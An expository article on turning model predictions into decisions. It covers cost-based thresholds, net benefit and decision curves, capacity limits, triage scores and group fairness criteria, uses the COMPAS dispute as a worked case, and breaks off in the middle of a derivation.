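# Decision rules in AI systems: making them serve ethical standards and intended outcomes, and checking that they do

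## What a decision rule is and how it differs from a prediction

A decision rule is a procedure that turns a model's output, and any other inputs, into an action. Courts use such rules to help decide whom to hold before trial, hospitals to decide which patients a nurse should see first, and lenders to decide who gets credit. The model's output for one case is a score, often an estimate of the probability that something will happen or is true. In machine learning, "prediction" covers both, so a model can predict whether a borrower will repay next year or whether a payment made yesterday was fraudulent. A score affects the person it describes only when a person or a program acts on it, and the same score can lead to different actions.

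An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the same loan, and a model uses each person's credit history to estimate the probability that they will repay. The table lists the model's five possible scores and the number of people at each score who would repay if they got the loan. A real bank cannot observe whether the applicants it turns away would have repaid.

| Score | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Bank A | Bank B |
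|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 10 | lends | lends |
| 0.90 | 300 | 270 | 30 | lends | lends |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 40 | refuses | lends |
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 90 | refuses | refuses |
| 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 80 | refuses | refuses |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 500 loans | 700 loans |

Two banks buy these scores. Bank A charges low interest, so one default wipes out its earnings on many good loans, and it lends only to people who score 0.90 or more. Bank B charges more and lends to people who score 0.80 or more. The banks agree on the scores, but Bank B lends to 200 people with a score of 0.80 whom Bank A refuses, and this difference comes from the banks' cutoffs rather than the model.

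### Counting the outcomes

The target is what the developers train the model to predict, here repayment. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the target is true. Here it is 75%, because 750 of the 1,000 applicants would repay. If repayment counts as the "positive" outcome, every applicant falls into one of four classes. Bank A lends to 460 people who would repay (true positives) and 40 who would default (false positives). It refuses 290 who would have repaid (false negatives) and 210 who would have defaulted (true negatives).

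| Measure | What it is here | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share of those who would repay who get a loan | 460 of 750, or 61% | 620 of 750, or 83% |
| False positive rate | Share of those who would default who get a loan | 40 of 250, or 16% | 80 of 250, or 32% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of loans that go to people who would repay | 460 of 500, or 92% | 620 of 700, or 89% |

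Bank B lends to more of the good borrowers, but also to twice as many of the bad ones. With these scores, a bank can't lend to more good borrowers by changing its cutoff without also lending to more bad ones.

Accuracy, the share of all cases in which the yes or no decision matches what would happen, is a poor guide to which bank has the better rule. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the standard result that a cutoff at one half makes the fewest errors. In the example, that cutoff would produce 900 loans and an accuracy of 81%, against 79% for Bank B and 67% for Bank A. But counting errors this way treats a default and a missed good customer as equally bad, which is rarely true for a lender, so Bank A would be foolish to adopt the more accurate rule.

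Analysts of lending often treat default as the positive outcome. *Classification* warns that false positives and false negatives then swap meanings.

The scores in the example are also calibrated, which means that among cases with a score of p, a share p turn out positive. Of the 200 people with a score of 0.80, exactly 160 would repay. Calibration describes the group as a whole, so 0.80 shouldn't be read as one applicant's own chance of repaying. For example, the 200 might be 100 people from one town, of whom 90 would repay, and 100 from another, of whom 70 would. The score would still be calibrated overall, but it would be too low for the first town and too high for the second.

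### The parts of a rule

Choosing what to predict settles part of what a rule is for. A bank that trains its model to predict default within two years counts a borrower who defaults in the third year as a success. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two possible aims using homelessness services in the United States. Many jurisdictions rank people with a tool called the VI-SPDAT, which assesses the chance that someone will return to homelessness within two years without further housing support. The people at highest risk may not be those whom housing would help most, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit can select different people. Raji and colleagues see a case for each, and want agencies to choose openly instead of inheriting the choice from a tool that somebody else built. The prediction target is often also a proxy, a measurable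 stand-in for what the decision is about.

The threshold is the score at or above which the rule acts, which is 0.90 for Bank A and 0.80 for Bank B. A lender's threshold depends on the profit from a repaid loan, the loss from a default and what the money could earn elsewhere, as Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) show in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*.

Many rules also operate under a limit on how many people can be served. If Bank B had money for only 600 loans, it would lend to the 500 people with the highest scores and then have 100 loans left for 200 applicants with identical scores. It could choose among them by lottery. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, allow for such lotteries by defining a rule as a function that assigns each person a probability of getting the resource, with the average probability capped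 at the available capacity. They object to treating the cap as fixed. Expanding a programme that reaches too few people may do far more good than perfecting the ranking, though which does more good depends on the programme. They compare the two for German employment services and for cash transfers in Ethiopia.

A rule may contain group-specific terms, such as a threshold of 0.90 for one group and 0.80 for another, usually so that the decisions meet a fairness criterion.

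Abstention is the option of not deciding, or of passing the case to a person. Under the simple rule in Doku's (2026) *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, a system acts if its confidence in the prediction is at least some level t, and otherwise falls back on a safe default such as manual review. Confidence is separate from the score, since a bank can be quite sure that an applicant is a bad risk. Doku proves that raising t never makes the remaining automatic decisions less reliable if and only if no band of lower-confidence cases is more accurate than the cases above it. On film ratings split by date, a confidence measure based on the number of past observations broke this pattern as often as random abstention did, because the plentiful old data no longer reflected current tastes.

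It also matters who handles the cases that the model does not decide. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) distinguishes learning to reject, in which developers train the system to abstain without considering who handles the case next, from learning to defer, in which they take that expert into account during training. A bank that uses learning to defer sends an applicant to a loan officer when the officer is likely to judge better than the model. Uncertainty in the model's prediction is not enough reason to defer, because the officer may be no more certain.

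Finally, a rule may permit human override, which means a person can decide against the rule's recommendation. The institution decides how easy that is. Raji and colleagues cite HB463, a state law on pretrial release that requires judges to either follow the risk score's recommendation or file a reason for deciding otherwise.

### The modeler and the decision-maker

Scantamburlo and colleagues distinguish two roles. The prediction-modeler builds the model and tries to make it predict well, while the decision-maker chooses the action in pursuit of another goal, such as profit, possibly within fairness constraints. In a bank, the modeler may be an outside software company or the data science department, while managers make the decisions. Neither can do the job alone, and the framework specifies the minimum that each must provide to the other.

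The decision-maker has to tell the modeler what to predict. The modeler has to provide a model that yields probabilities, a report of how well it performs and, if the raw scores are not calibrated, a function that converts them into probabilities. A label of "will repay" or "won't repay" is generally not enough. If the modeler labeled everyone who scored above one half "will repay" and handed over only the labels, Bank A would see 900 people marked as good risks and could not identify the 500 it wants.

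A decision-maker who also cares about fairness between groups must specify the groups. The modeler must then calibrate the scores for each group separately and report how each group's members are distributed across the range of scores. Without this information, the bank cannot work out how a given threshold would affect each group. Scantamburlo and colleagues derive these requirements only for group criteria that researchers have already analysed, and they expect other criteria to require other information.

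From this division they draw the stronger conclusion that only a decision system, not a prediction model, can be fair or unfair. They give two reasons: predictions have no direct impact on anyone, and people can use the same predictions in different ways. The loan example illustrates the second reason. Suppose that 500 of the applicants are under 30, including 250 of the 500 people with scores of 0.90 or more but only 50 of the 200 people at 0.80. Bank A then lends to half of the younger applicants and half of the older ones, while Bank B lends to 60% of the younger and 80% of the older. Someone who thinks that fairness requires equal rates of lending would call Bank A fair and Bank B unfair, although both use the same model. Fairness can also depend on what action follows the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports an argument from Mayson and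 Grant that if a tool wrongly flags more Black inmates than white inmates as likely to reoffend, this seems unfair when the flag leads to prison but not when it leads to helpful services.

Lazar and Stone (2023) argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* that models themselves can be judged morally. They hold that a model is just only if its developers could not improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately reducing it for advantaged ones. They want to keep this standard separate from the ethics of decisions, partly to avoid circular reasoning. A bank that justifies a refusal by pointing to the prediction would be reasoning in a circle if the prediction could be evaluated only by the refusals it leads to.

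Both positions give modelers duties, and Scantamburlo and colleagues' list already includes calibration for each group. But a model can be calibrated for a group and still serve it badly. It could give every recent immigrant a score of 0.75, be perfectly calibrated because 75% of them repay, and still sort everyone else finely into good and bad risks. Reliable immigrants would then never reach either bank's threshold. The modeler's report would reveal this problem, but the list of deliverables doesn't require anyone to fix it, whereas Lazar and Stone's principle does if a fix is available without undue burden. Their position seems stronger on this point, even if the harm occurs only when the banks refuse loans.

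Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues by contrast that even the decision system is too small a unit to assess. On this view, an algorithm's statistics have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and assessment should cover the whole organisation around the algorithm, including whether a person can get an explanation or appeal a decision.

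The two roles are also less separate in some systems than the framework suggests, as Scantamburlo and colleagues admit. In a fully automated system, one function may perform both. And some fairness techniques alter the training data or the training itself, which works only if the decision-maker commits to a particular rule in advance. The modeler can then take over making the decisions fair, but the decision-maker can no longer change the rule. A fixed rule also means the model can be less precise. If Bank A will never change its threshold of 0.90, it doesn't matter if the model confuses a 0.20 with a 0.55, because the bank refuses both. But Bank B could not safely use that model for a new product with a threshold of 0.50.

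The roles can merge without anyone planning it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution as four responsibilities, then describes how they merged in the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit bureau. Because the lender simply adopted the bureau's score, the score legally counted as the decision. In the book's ethical interpretation, whoever is responsible for a recommendation is also responsible for the decision when the lender adopts that recommendation without exercising any judgement.

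### Two questions about any rule

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes an algorithmic decision as a combination of ethical norms about which decisions are correct and beliefs that come from a model and its data. Either part can be wrong, so the norms and the beliefs need to be assessed separately.

One question is whether the rule serves the right ends. Is repayment the right target for a lender that exists to help poor districts? How many good applicants may a bank turn away to avoid one default? A derivation can prove which threshold follows from a given weighting of the harms, but not that the weighting is right. People use moral argument to judge the weighting, and surveys to ask the public or those affected how they would weigh the harms.

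The other question is whether the rule achieves its ends, and a good prediction score is weak evidence that it does. Raji and colleagues give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning tool with a reported AUC above 0.80. This means that it would rank a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it more than 80% of the time. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged too many without it, and staff grew tired of the alerts. Even a tool that predicts well helps only if it leads staff to act differently and those actions are effective.

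Controlled tests, audits of past decisions, estimates from observational data, randomised trials and staged pilots all bear on this second question, but they examine different links between score and outcome. In research on pretrial release, benchmark studies compare scores with later offences, laboratory studies record how people decide when they see a score, and field experiments vary whether a judge sees the score and then follow the defendants. An audit can also help answer which ends a rule should serve, if it finds that the rule targets a proxy nobody would defend. Often there is no evidence on some of the links. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes extensive material evaluating its risk assessment tool but does not report how judges' release decisions change with the score.

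## Setting a threshold from the costs and benefits of acting

A decision-maker who can put a value on helping a true case, and a cost on acting on anyone else, can work out the threshold by arithmetic. Let B be the gain from acting on a true case, compared with leaving that person alone, and let C be the cost of acting on someone who isn't one. For a person with probability p of being a case, acting brings the gain B with probability p and the cost C with probability 1 − p. On average, acting does more good than harm when

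pB > (1 − p)C

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C / (B + C).

If B is nine times C, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. A doctor with those values should treat a patient who has an 11% chance of disease, even though the patient is probably healthy. *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out the same derivation for medical treatment and adds that the ratio of C to B is usually subjective, so clinicians and patients may want different thresholds. The threshold depends only on this ratio. Surveys can supply values for B and C, but whose values should count is a moral question.

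*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived the general form for machine learning, starting from a table of four costs, one for each combination of action and true state. C is the cost of a false positive minus the cost of a true negative, and B is the cost of a false negative minus the cost of a true positive. Both should be positive. If C were zero or less, acting would never hurt, and the best rule would be to act on everyone. Multiplying all four costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the threshold.

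The formula gives one half, the cutoff that makes the fewest errors, only when B equals C. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms build in this cutoff, because their designers wanted them to maximise accuracy. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the popular software library scikit-learn, states that the library applies 0.5 by default and that this is "most likely not optimal". A developer who keeps the default is in effect treating B and C as equal.

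Developers can move the threshold by altering the training data. Elkan proves that with an algorithm that uses a 50% threshold, they can get the effect of a 10% threshold by keeping only a ninth of the negative examples or giving each a ninth of the weight. But Elkan also argues that this has little effect on two common families of methods, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, and recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the threshold to the model's probabilities.

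That approach works only if the probabilities are right for the patients being scored. Suppose a hospital adopts a model from a place where 10% of patients had the disease, but only 5% of its own patients have it, and the two populations don't differ in any other way. Elkan's correction formula would then lower a score of 10% to 5%. A hospital that kept the old scores would treat many patients whose real risk was below its threshold.

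B and C can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the refusal annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these values, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%.

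Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German credit dataset, which the scikit-learn example also uses, comes with a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would repay, and 0 to the two correct decisions. The 5 is money lost, while the 1 is profit the bank never received. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same entry. Correcting the table doesn't change the threshold, which is still to refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default, but it does change the totals. If a bank lends to one customer who repays and one who defaults, and refuses one of each kind, it loses 4 overall. If it lends to four customers who all repay, it gains 4. The true difference is 8, but the faulty table gives 6.

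### Net benefit and decision curves

The odds of the threshold can also serve as an exchange rate for evaluating the rule. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. With n people and a threshold of t, net benefit is

(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t).

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, the method built on this measure, in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method that was more informative about clinical value than the usual statistics but easier to use than a full decision analysis. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One separated the men with cancer from the others better (an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor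 can't determine from those two facts which model to use, or whether to use either.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are true cases, and a model with a 10% threshold flags 350 people, 80 of them true cases. Its net benefit is 0.08 − 0.27/9 = 0.05, which is as good as finding 50 true cases with no false alarms. Acting on everyone would reach all 100 cases along with 900 other people, for a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0. Acting on nobody also has a net benefit of 0, but it is more accurate than the model, because it is right about 900 people and the model is right about 710.

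Hoessly (2026) simplifies these comparisons in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*. A rule beats acting on nobody exactly when the share of true cases among the people it flags is above the threshold, and it beats acting on everyone exactly when the share among the people it doesn't flag is below the threshold. In the example, 80 of the 350 people flagged are true cases (23%), as are 20 of the 650 not flagged (3%).

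A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. The table lists net benefit in the same way for a clinic that can't move the cutoff because it receives only the 350 flags, not the scores behind them.

| Threshold | False positives that cancel one true positive | Net benefit of following the flags | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.074 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.066 | 0.053 |
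| 10% | 9 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.013 | −0.125 |
| 25% | 3 | −0.010 | −0.200 |

Acting only on flagged patients is the best available policy for a clinic with a threshold between 3% and 23%. A clinic worried enough about missed cases to set a lower threshold should act on everyone, and one worried enough about needless treatment to set a higher threshold should act on nobody.

Current guidance for medical AI recommends that every evaluation report net benefit, along with the AUC, a calibration plot and a plot of the scores of people with and without the condition. The guidance comes from a review of 32 measures by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a version of which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).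 They argue that a high AUC is not enough to make a model useful. If developers divided every probability from a cancer model by 100, its AUC would stay the same, but even women at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for major surgery.

They want doctors to set thresholds on medical grounds, and they object to the common statistical shortcut of choosing the cutoff that maximises sensitivity (the true positive rate) plus specificity (the share of non-cases that the rule doesn't flag). This shortcut treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine, and implies that the best threshold is the base rate. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold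 means accepting up to 19 needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, while a 40% threshold means accepting at most three for every two.

In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 and a net benefit of 0.44 at the 10% threshold. Advanced surgery for all the women would have had a net benefit of about 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer. So a model can separate cases from non-cases very well and still add little at a particular threshold. ADNEX did beat both default policies across the clinicians' whole range of thresholds.

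A miscalibrated model can do worse than the defaults of acting on everyone or on nobody. If it overestimates risk, it flags low-risk people, and the rule may become worse than acting on nobody. If it underestimates risk, the rule may miss so many true cases that acting on everyone would be better. Hoessly also cautions that an observed net benefit varies from sample to sample and advises showing that uncertainty. Van Calster and colleagues generally recommend reporting confidence intervals but exempt measures of clinical utility, because statisticians disagree about whether intervals help there. Readers would still want to know how much of ADNEX's margin of about 0.01 could be due to chance.

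### When capacity sets the cutoff

A cost-based threshold can serve as the cutoff only if the institution can act on everyone above it. If a clinic has places for only 100 of the 350 people flagged in the example, the cutoff falls where the places run out. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, states that the best policy is then to estimate how much each person would gain and serve those with the largest expected gains until capacity is full, leaving out anyone whose expected gain isn't positive. The cost-based threshold still sets the minimum for being served. The number of people who fall between that minimum and the capacity cutoff is a rough measure of the benefit lost to limited capacity.

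Perdomo asks whether an agency in this position should spend its next euro on better predictions or on more places. The "prediction-access ratio" divides the welfare gained from a small expansion of capacity by the welfare gained from a small improvement in prediction. In a model where gains follow a normal distribution and the agency observes only some of the characteristics that determine them, the ratio is roughly γ/α. α is the share of the population that the agency can serve, and γ is the square root of the share of variance in gains that the predictor explains. If the predictor explains 4% of the variance, γ is 0.2, and with places for 2% of people the ratio is about 10. One more percentage point of capacity then increases welfare about ten times as much as raising γ by 0.01, because better predictions only improve the choice of the few people served, while each new place helps an additional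 person. Adding places is therefore the better use of money unless that percentage point costs over ten times as much as the improvement in prediction.

Perdomo limits the result to services that help most people who get them, such as vaccines or tutoring. An invasive medical test is different, because a good prediction also spares people the test would harm. The agency must also know its costs and be able to estimate the service's effect directly, which is often difficult.

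Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, reach a similar result for agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. They measure success by the share of those people whom the agency screens, and they assume that screening anyone else does no harm. In their mathematical model, better prediction helps most when the predictor explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. When it explains between 15% and 85%, a small increase in screening capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in the share of variation explained. This holds if the agency can't yet screen as many people as are in need, and if people in need make up between 3% and 50% of the population.

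They then tested this on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers. They trained a model to predict how long each spell of unemployment would last, and it explained 15% of the variance, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment. An office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have found 28% of the long-term cases. Screening 25% would have found 56% of them, and finding three-quarters would have required screening about 40%. Replacing the model with a decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper reduced the policy's value by only 1% to 8%, and the office could make up the loss by screening more people.

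These comparisons set a percentage point of capacity against a percentage point of explained variance, though the two may cost very different amounts. They also assume that screening the wrong jobseeker does no harm, although it uses up a caseworker's time. A 2026 follow-up by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, on the design of allocation problems, drops the earlier assumption of normally distributed data. Agencies instead use their own records to compute how each design choice would change welfare. At the best design for a given budget, the last euro spent on capacity does as much good as the last euro spent on prediction. If one does more good than the other, the agency should move money towards it. Other studies they cite show how much the answer depends on the programme. Early warning systems in Wisconsin schools could deliver much of their value without predicting risk for individual pupils,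 but outreach to prevent evictions worked substantially better when it targeted individuals instead of neighbourhoods.

### High risk and high benefit

The threshold formula uses one value, B, for the gain from acting on any true case. If a treatment works for only half of the true cases, the average gain is half as large and the threshold should rise. This correction is simple if the treatment works equally often at every level of risk, but the patients at highest risk may be the ones it can't help.

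Good predictions can hide the harm a rule does. Suppose doctors withhold a treatment from patients predicted to do badly. Those patients do badly, partly because they went untreated, and the model looks accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies and show that a model can discriminate well or be well calibrated after deployment and still make patients worse off.

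Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose a score that accounts for what acting would change. Their main example is a judge who either releases a defendant or sets cash bail. Each defendant has a potential outcome under each decision, either a new arrest or none, which gives four types of defendant. A "safe" defendant is not arrested again under either decision, and a "hopeless" one is arrested again under both. A "preventable" defendant is arrested again only if released, and a "backlash" defendant only if bail is set. The triage score consists of the estimated probabilities that a defendant belongs to each type, and the best decision is the one with the highest expected utility across the four.

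The utilities count a new arrest after release as a loss of 1, with separate losses for bail itself and for a new arrest after bail. Imai and colleagues also include regret, a penalty that applies whenever the decision not taken would have led to no new arrest. The table follows their scheme with illustrative values of 0.2 for bail, 1 for a new arrest after bail, and 0.5 for regret about either decision.

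| Type | New arrest if released | New arrest if bail is set | Utility of release | Utility of bail | Advantage of bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | −1.5 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Suppose one group of 100 defendants has 60 safe, 30 preventable and 10 hopeless, and another group of 100 has 50 safe, 5 preventable, 10 backlash and 35 hopeless. In both groups, 40 people would have a new arrest if released, so a perfectly calibrated risk score could be 40% for everyone. Yet setting bail gains 25 units of utility in the first group and loses 27.5 in the second.

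A risk score is the special case in which utility depends only on the decision and on what would happen after release. Safe and backlash defendants must then have the same utilities, and so must preventable and hopeless ones. In this scheme, that means setting both the cost of an arrest after bail and the regret about not having set bail to zero. Bail then raises utility by 0.8 for anyone who would have a new arrest if released and lowers it by 0.7 for anyone else. With these values as B and C, the threshold C / (B + C) is 47%. A judge who followed it would release both groups, including the 30 people in the first whose new arrests bail would have prevented.

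Imai and colleagues apply these utilities to data from a randomised trial in Utah, but they haven't built a triage score for any court to use.

### Judging decisions by outcomes that did not happen

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person. If a judge sets bail and the defendant has no new arrest, nobody can tell from the records whether bail prevented an arrest (a "preventable" case) or there would have been none anyway (a "safe" case). Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each utility to be additive, meaning the sum of one term for the outcome of the chosen decision and another for the outcome of the alternative. The expected utility then depends only on how often new arrests would follow each decision among people with similar characteristics. Researchers can estimate those rates if they have recorded everything that influenced both the judge's decision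 and the outcome.

With the values in the table, the average advantage of bail is 1.5 times the reduction in the arrest rate, minus 0.2. Bail lowers the rate from 40% to 10% in the first group, for an advantage of 0.25 per person. It raises the rate from 40% to 45% in the second group, for a loss of 0.275 per person. These match the earlier results, but this calculation doesn't require knowing how many people of each type there are. Imai and colleagues cite a proof that additivity is necessary as well as sufficient for this kind of estimate.

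Additivity has odd consequences. For example, the table gives releasing a safe defendant a utility of −0.5, even though nothing went wrong and a harsher decision would have achieved no more. The regret applies because bail would also have led to no new arrest, and an additive utility can't cancel the regret when release worked just as well.

People disagree about whether unobservable outcomes should count at all. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients survive with a treatment and 20 without it. The treatment might save 30 people and kill nobody, or it might save 50 who would otherwise have died and kill 20 who would otherwise have lived. A trial would produce the same survival rates in both cases.

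In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2023) argue that the difference should matter to a doctor, which fits a common view in medicine and law that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. A doctor who counts each death caused as three times as important as each life saved would give the treatment in the first case and withhold it in the second, because 50 − 3 × 20 is negative. Mueller and Pearl also show that combining trial results with records of outcomes for patients who chose their own treatment can narrow the range of possibilities.

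The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn reject this approach. They hold that a doctor should compare the expected outcomes of each option and ignore the unobservable combinations. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, who work on causal inference, distinguish two meanings of harm that people in this dispute tend to confuse. A treatment can be harmful in the sense that the patient would have done better without it, or in the sense that it leads to worse outcomes than the alternative among similar patients. Which treatment a doctor should give can depend on which meaning the doctor uses.

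Dawid and Senn seem to have the stronger argument when the decision is about a rule for many people. Without the treatment, 80 of every 100 patients die instead of 50, so patients who don't know their own type would have good reason to want it. If an observable trait separated the patients the treatment kills from those it saves, the two groups' survival rates would differ, and a doctor could treat only the second group without relying on unobservable outcomes.

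The triage score is also closer to ordinary decision theory than the names of the four types suggest. Additivity requires the advantages of acting on preventable and backlash people to have the same total as those of acting on safe and hopeless people, and in the table both totals are −0.4. If acting has no drawback in itself, a harm caused must therefore weigh exactly as much as a harm prevented, which rules out the three-to-one weighting. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that with two decisions and two outcomes, ordinary utilities can always represent additive ones.

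Under the definition of regret they adopt, this equivalence still holds when there are more options, such as release, low bail, high bail and detention, although they maintain that it fails. It would fail if the regret about one option could depend on which other option the judge chose, but their definition rules that out. Each defendant's regret terms therefore add up to the same total whatever the judge does, except that the term for the chosen option drops out. An ordinary utility for that option can account for the missing term.

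## Fairness criteria for decisions and the conflicts between them

Net benefit and expected utility add up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. A threshold that is best overall can still harm one group much more than another, for example by refusing loans to many more of its good borrowers. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria for such differences, and most are versions of three conditions on the decision. In the table, D is 1 if the rule acts on a person and 0 if it doesn't, Y is 1 if the target is true of that person, and P₁ and P₂ are probabilities within two groups.

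| Criterion | Condition | What must be equal |
|---|---|---|
| Independence (demographic parity) | P₁(D = 1) = P₂(D = 1) | The share of each group on whom the rule acts |
| Separation (equalized odds) | P₁(D = 1 given Y = y) = P₂(D = 1 given Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1 | The true positive rate and the false positive rate |
| Sufficiency | P₁(Y = 1 given D = d) = P₂(Y = 1 given D = d), for d = 0 and d = 1 | The positive predictive value, and the share of true cases among people the rule passes over |

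Two weaker versions are common. Equal opportunity asks only for equal true positive rates, and predictive parity asks only for equal positive predictive values.

*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) traces the criteria to the single moral principle that people with an equal claim to a benefit should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. If the decision is the benefit and everyone has an equal claim to it, the principle yields independence. If the claim depends on the target, so that everyone who would repay deserves a loan equally, it yields separation. If the benefit is the target itself and people who receive the same decision have an equal claim to it, it yields sufficiency. This last reading fits loans badly, because being approved for a loan doesn't give anyone a claim to being a good borrower. A more natural argument for sufficiency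 is that a decision should carry the same information about people in both groups, so that nobody has reason to be more suspicious of approved applicants from one group.

Independence is the easiest criterion to check, but also the easiest to meet with poor decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a bank could select applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. Independence also rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ. US employment regulators use a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which every group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the earlier loan example, Bank A would pass and Bank B would fail, because Bank B's approval rate for younger applicants is only three-quarters of its rate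 for older ones.

### The COMPAS dispute

A 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, was a conflict between separation and sufficiency. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The table uses ProPublica's published counts.

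| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that error rates were the wrong test and that the tool satisfied sufficiency. Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores were in fact arrested again at roughly the same rate. The rates differed more among defendants with low scores, at 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants.

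*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a mistake in how ProPublica assembled the data had inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands, but it changes the predictive values. If the error rates are held fixed, correcting the arrest rate lowers the positive predictive value for all defendants from 61% to about 52%.

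A more serious problem is that arrests are only a proxy for crimes. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites federal figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, every row of the table after the first, except the share scored as higher risk, could be misleading.

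### Why the criteria conflict

Both sides had the arithmetic right, and Chouldechova showed why. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The rule acts on TPR × pN true cases, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each of these, it also acts on (1 − PPV)/PPV people who are not true cases, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing those false positives by the (1 − p)N people who are not true cases gives

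false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

Suppose a rule has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 50% and the other with a base rate of 20%. In the first group, the rule finds 300 of the 500 true cases and wrongly acts on 200 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, it finds 120 of the 200 true cases and wrongly acts on 80 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 10%.

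Differences in base rates account for much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates. By the same calculation, if Black defendants had had the same PPV and TPR as white defendants, their false positive rate would have been 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants.

Chouldechova showed that if base rates differ between groups and PPV is equal, the false positive and true positive rates can't both be equal. There are trivial exceptions, such as a rule so cautious that it produces no false positives in any group. But if sufficiency must hold in full, including for the people the rule passes over, the only sensible exception is a rule that makes no errors.

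Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem about scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for everyone else in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

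The core of the argument is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p. If true cases have an average score of x and everyone else an average of y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, so

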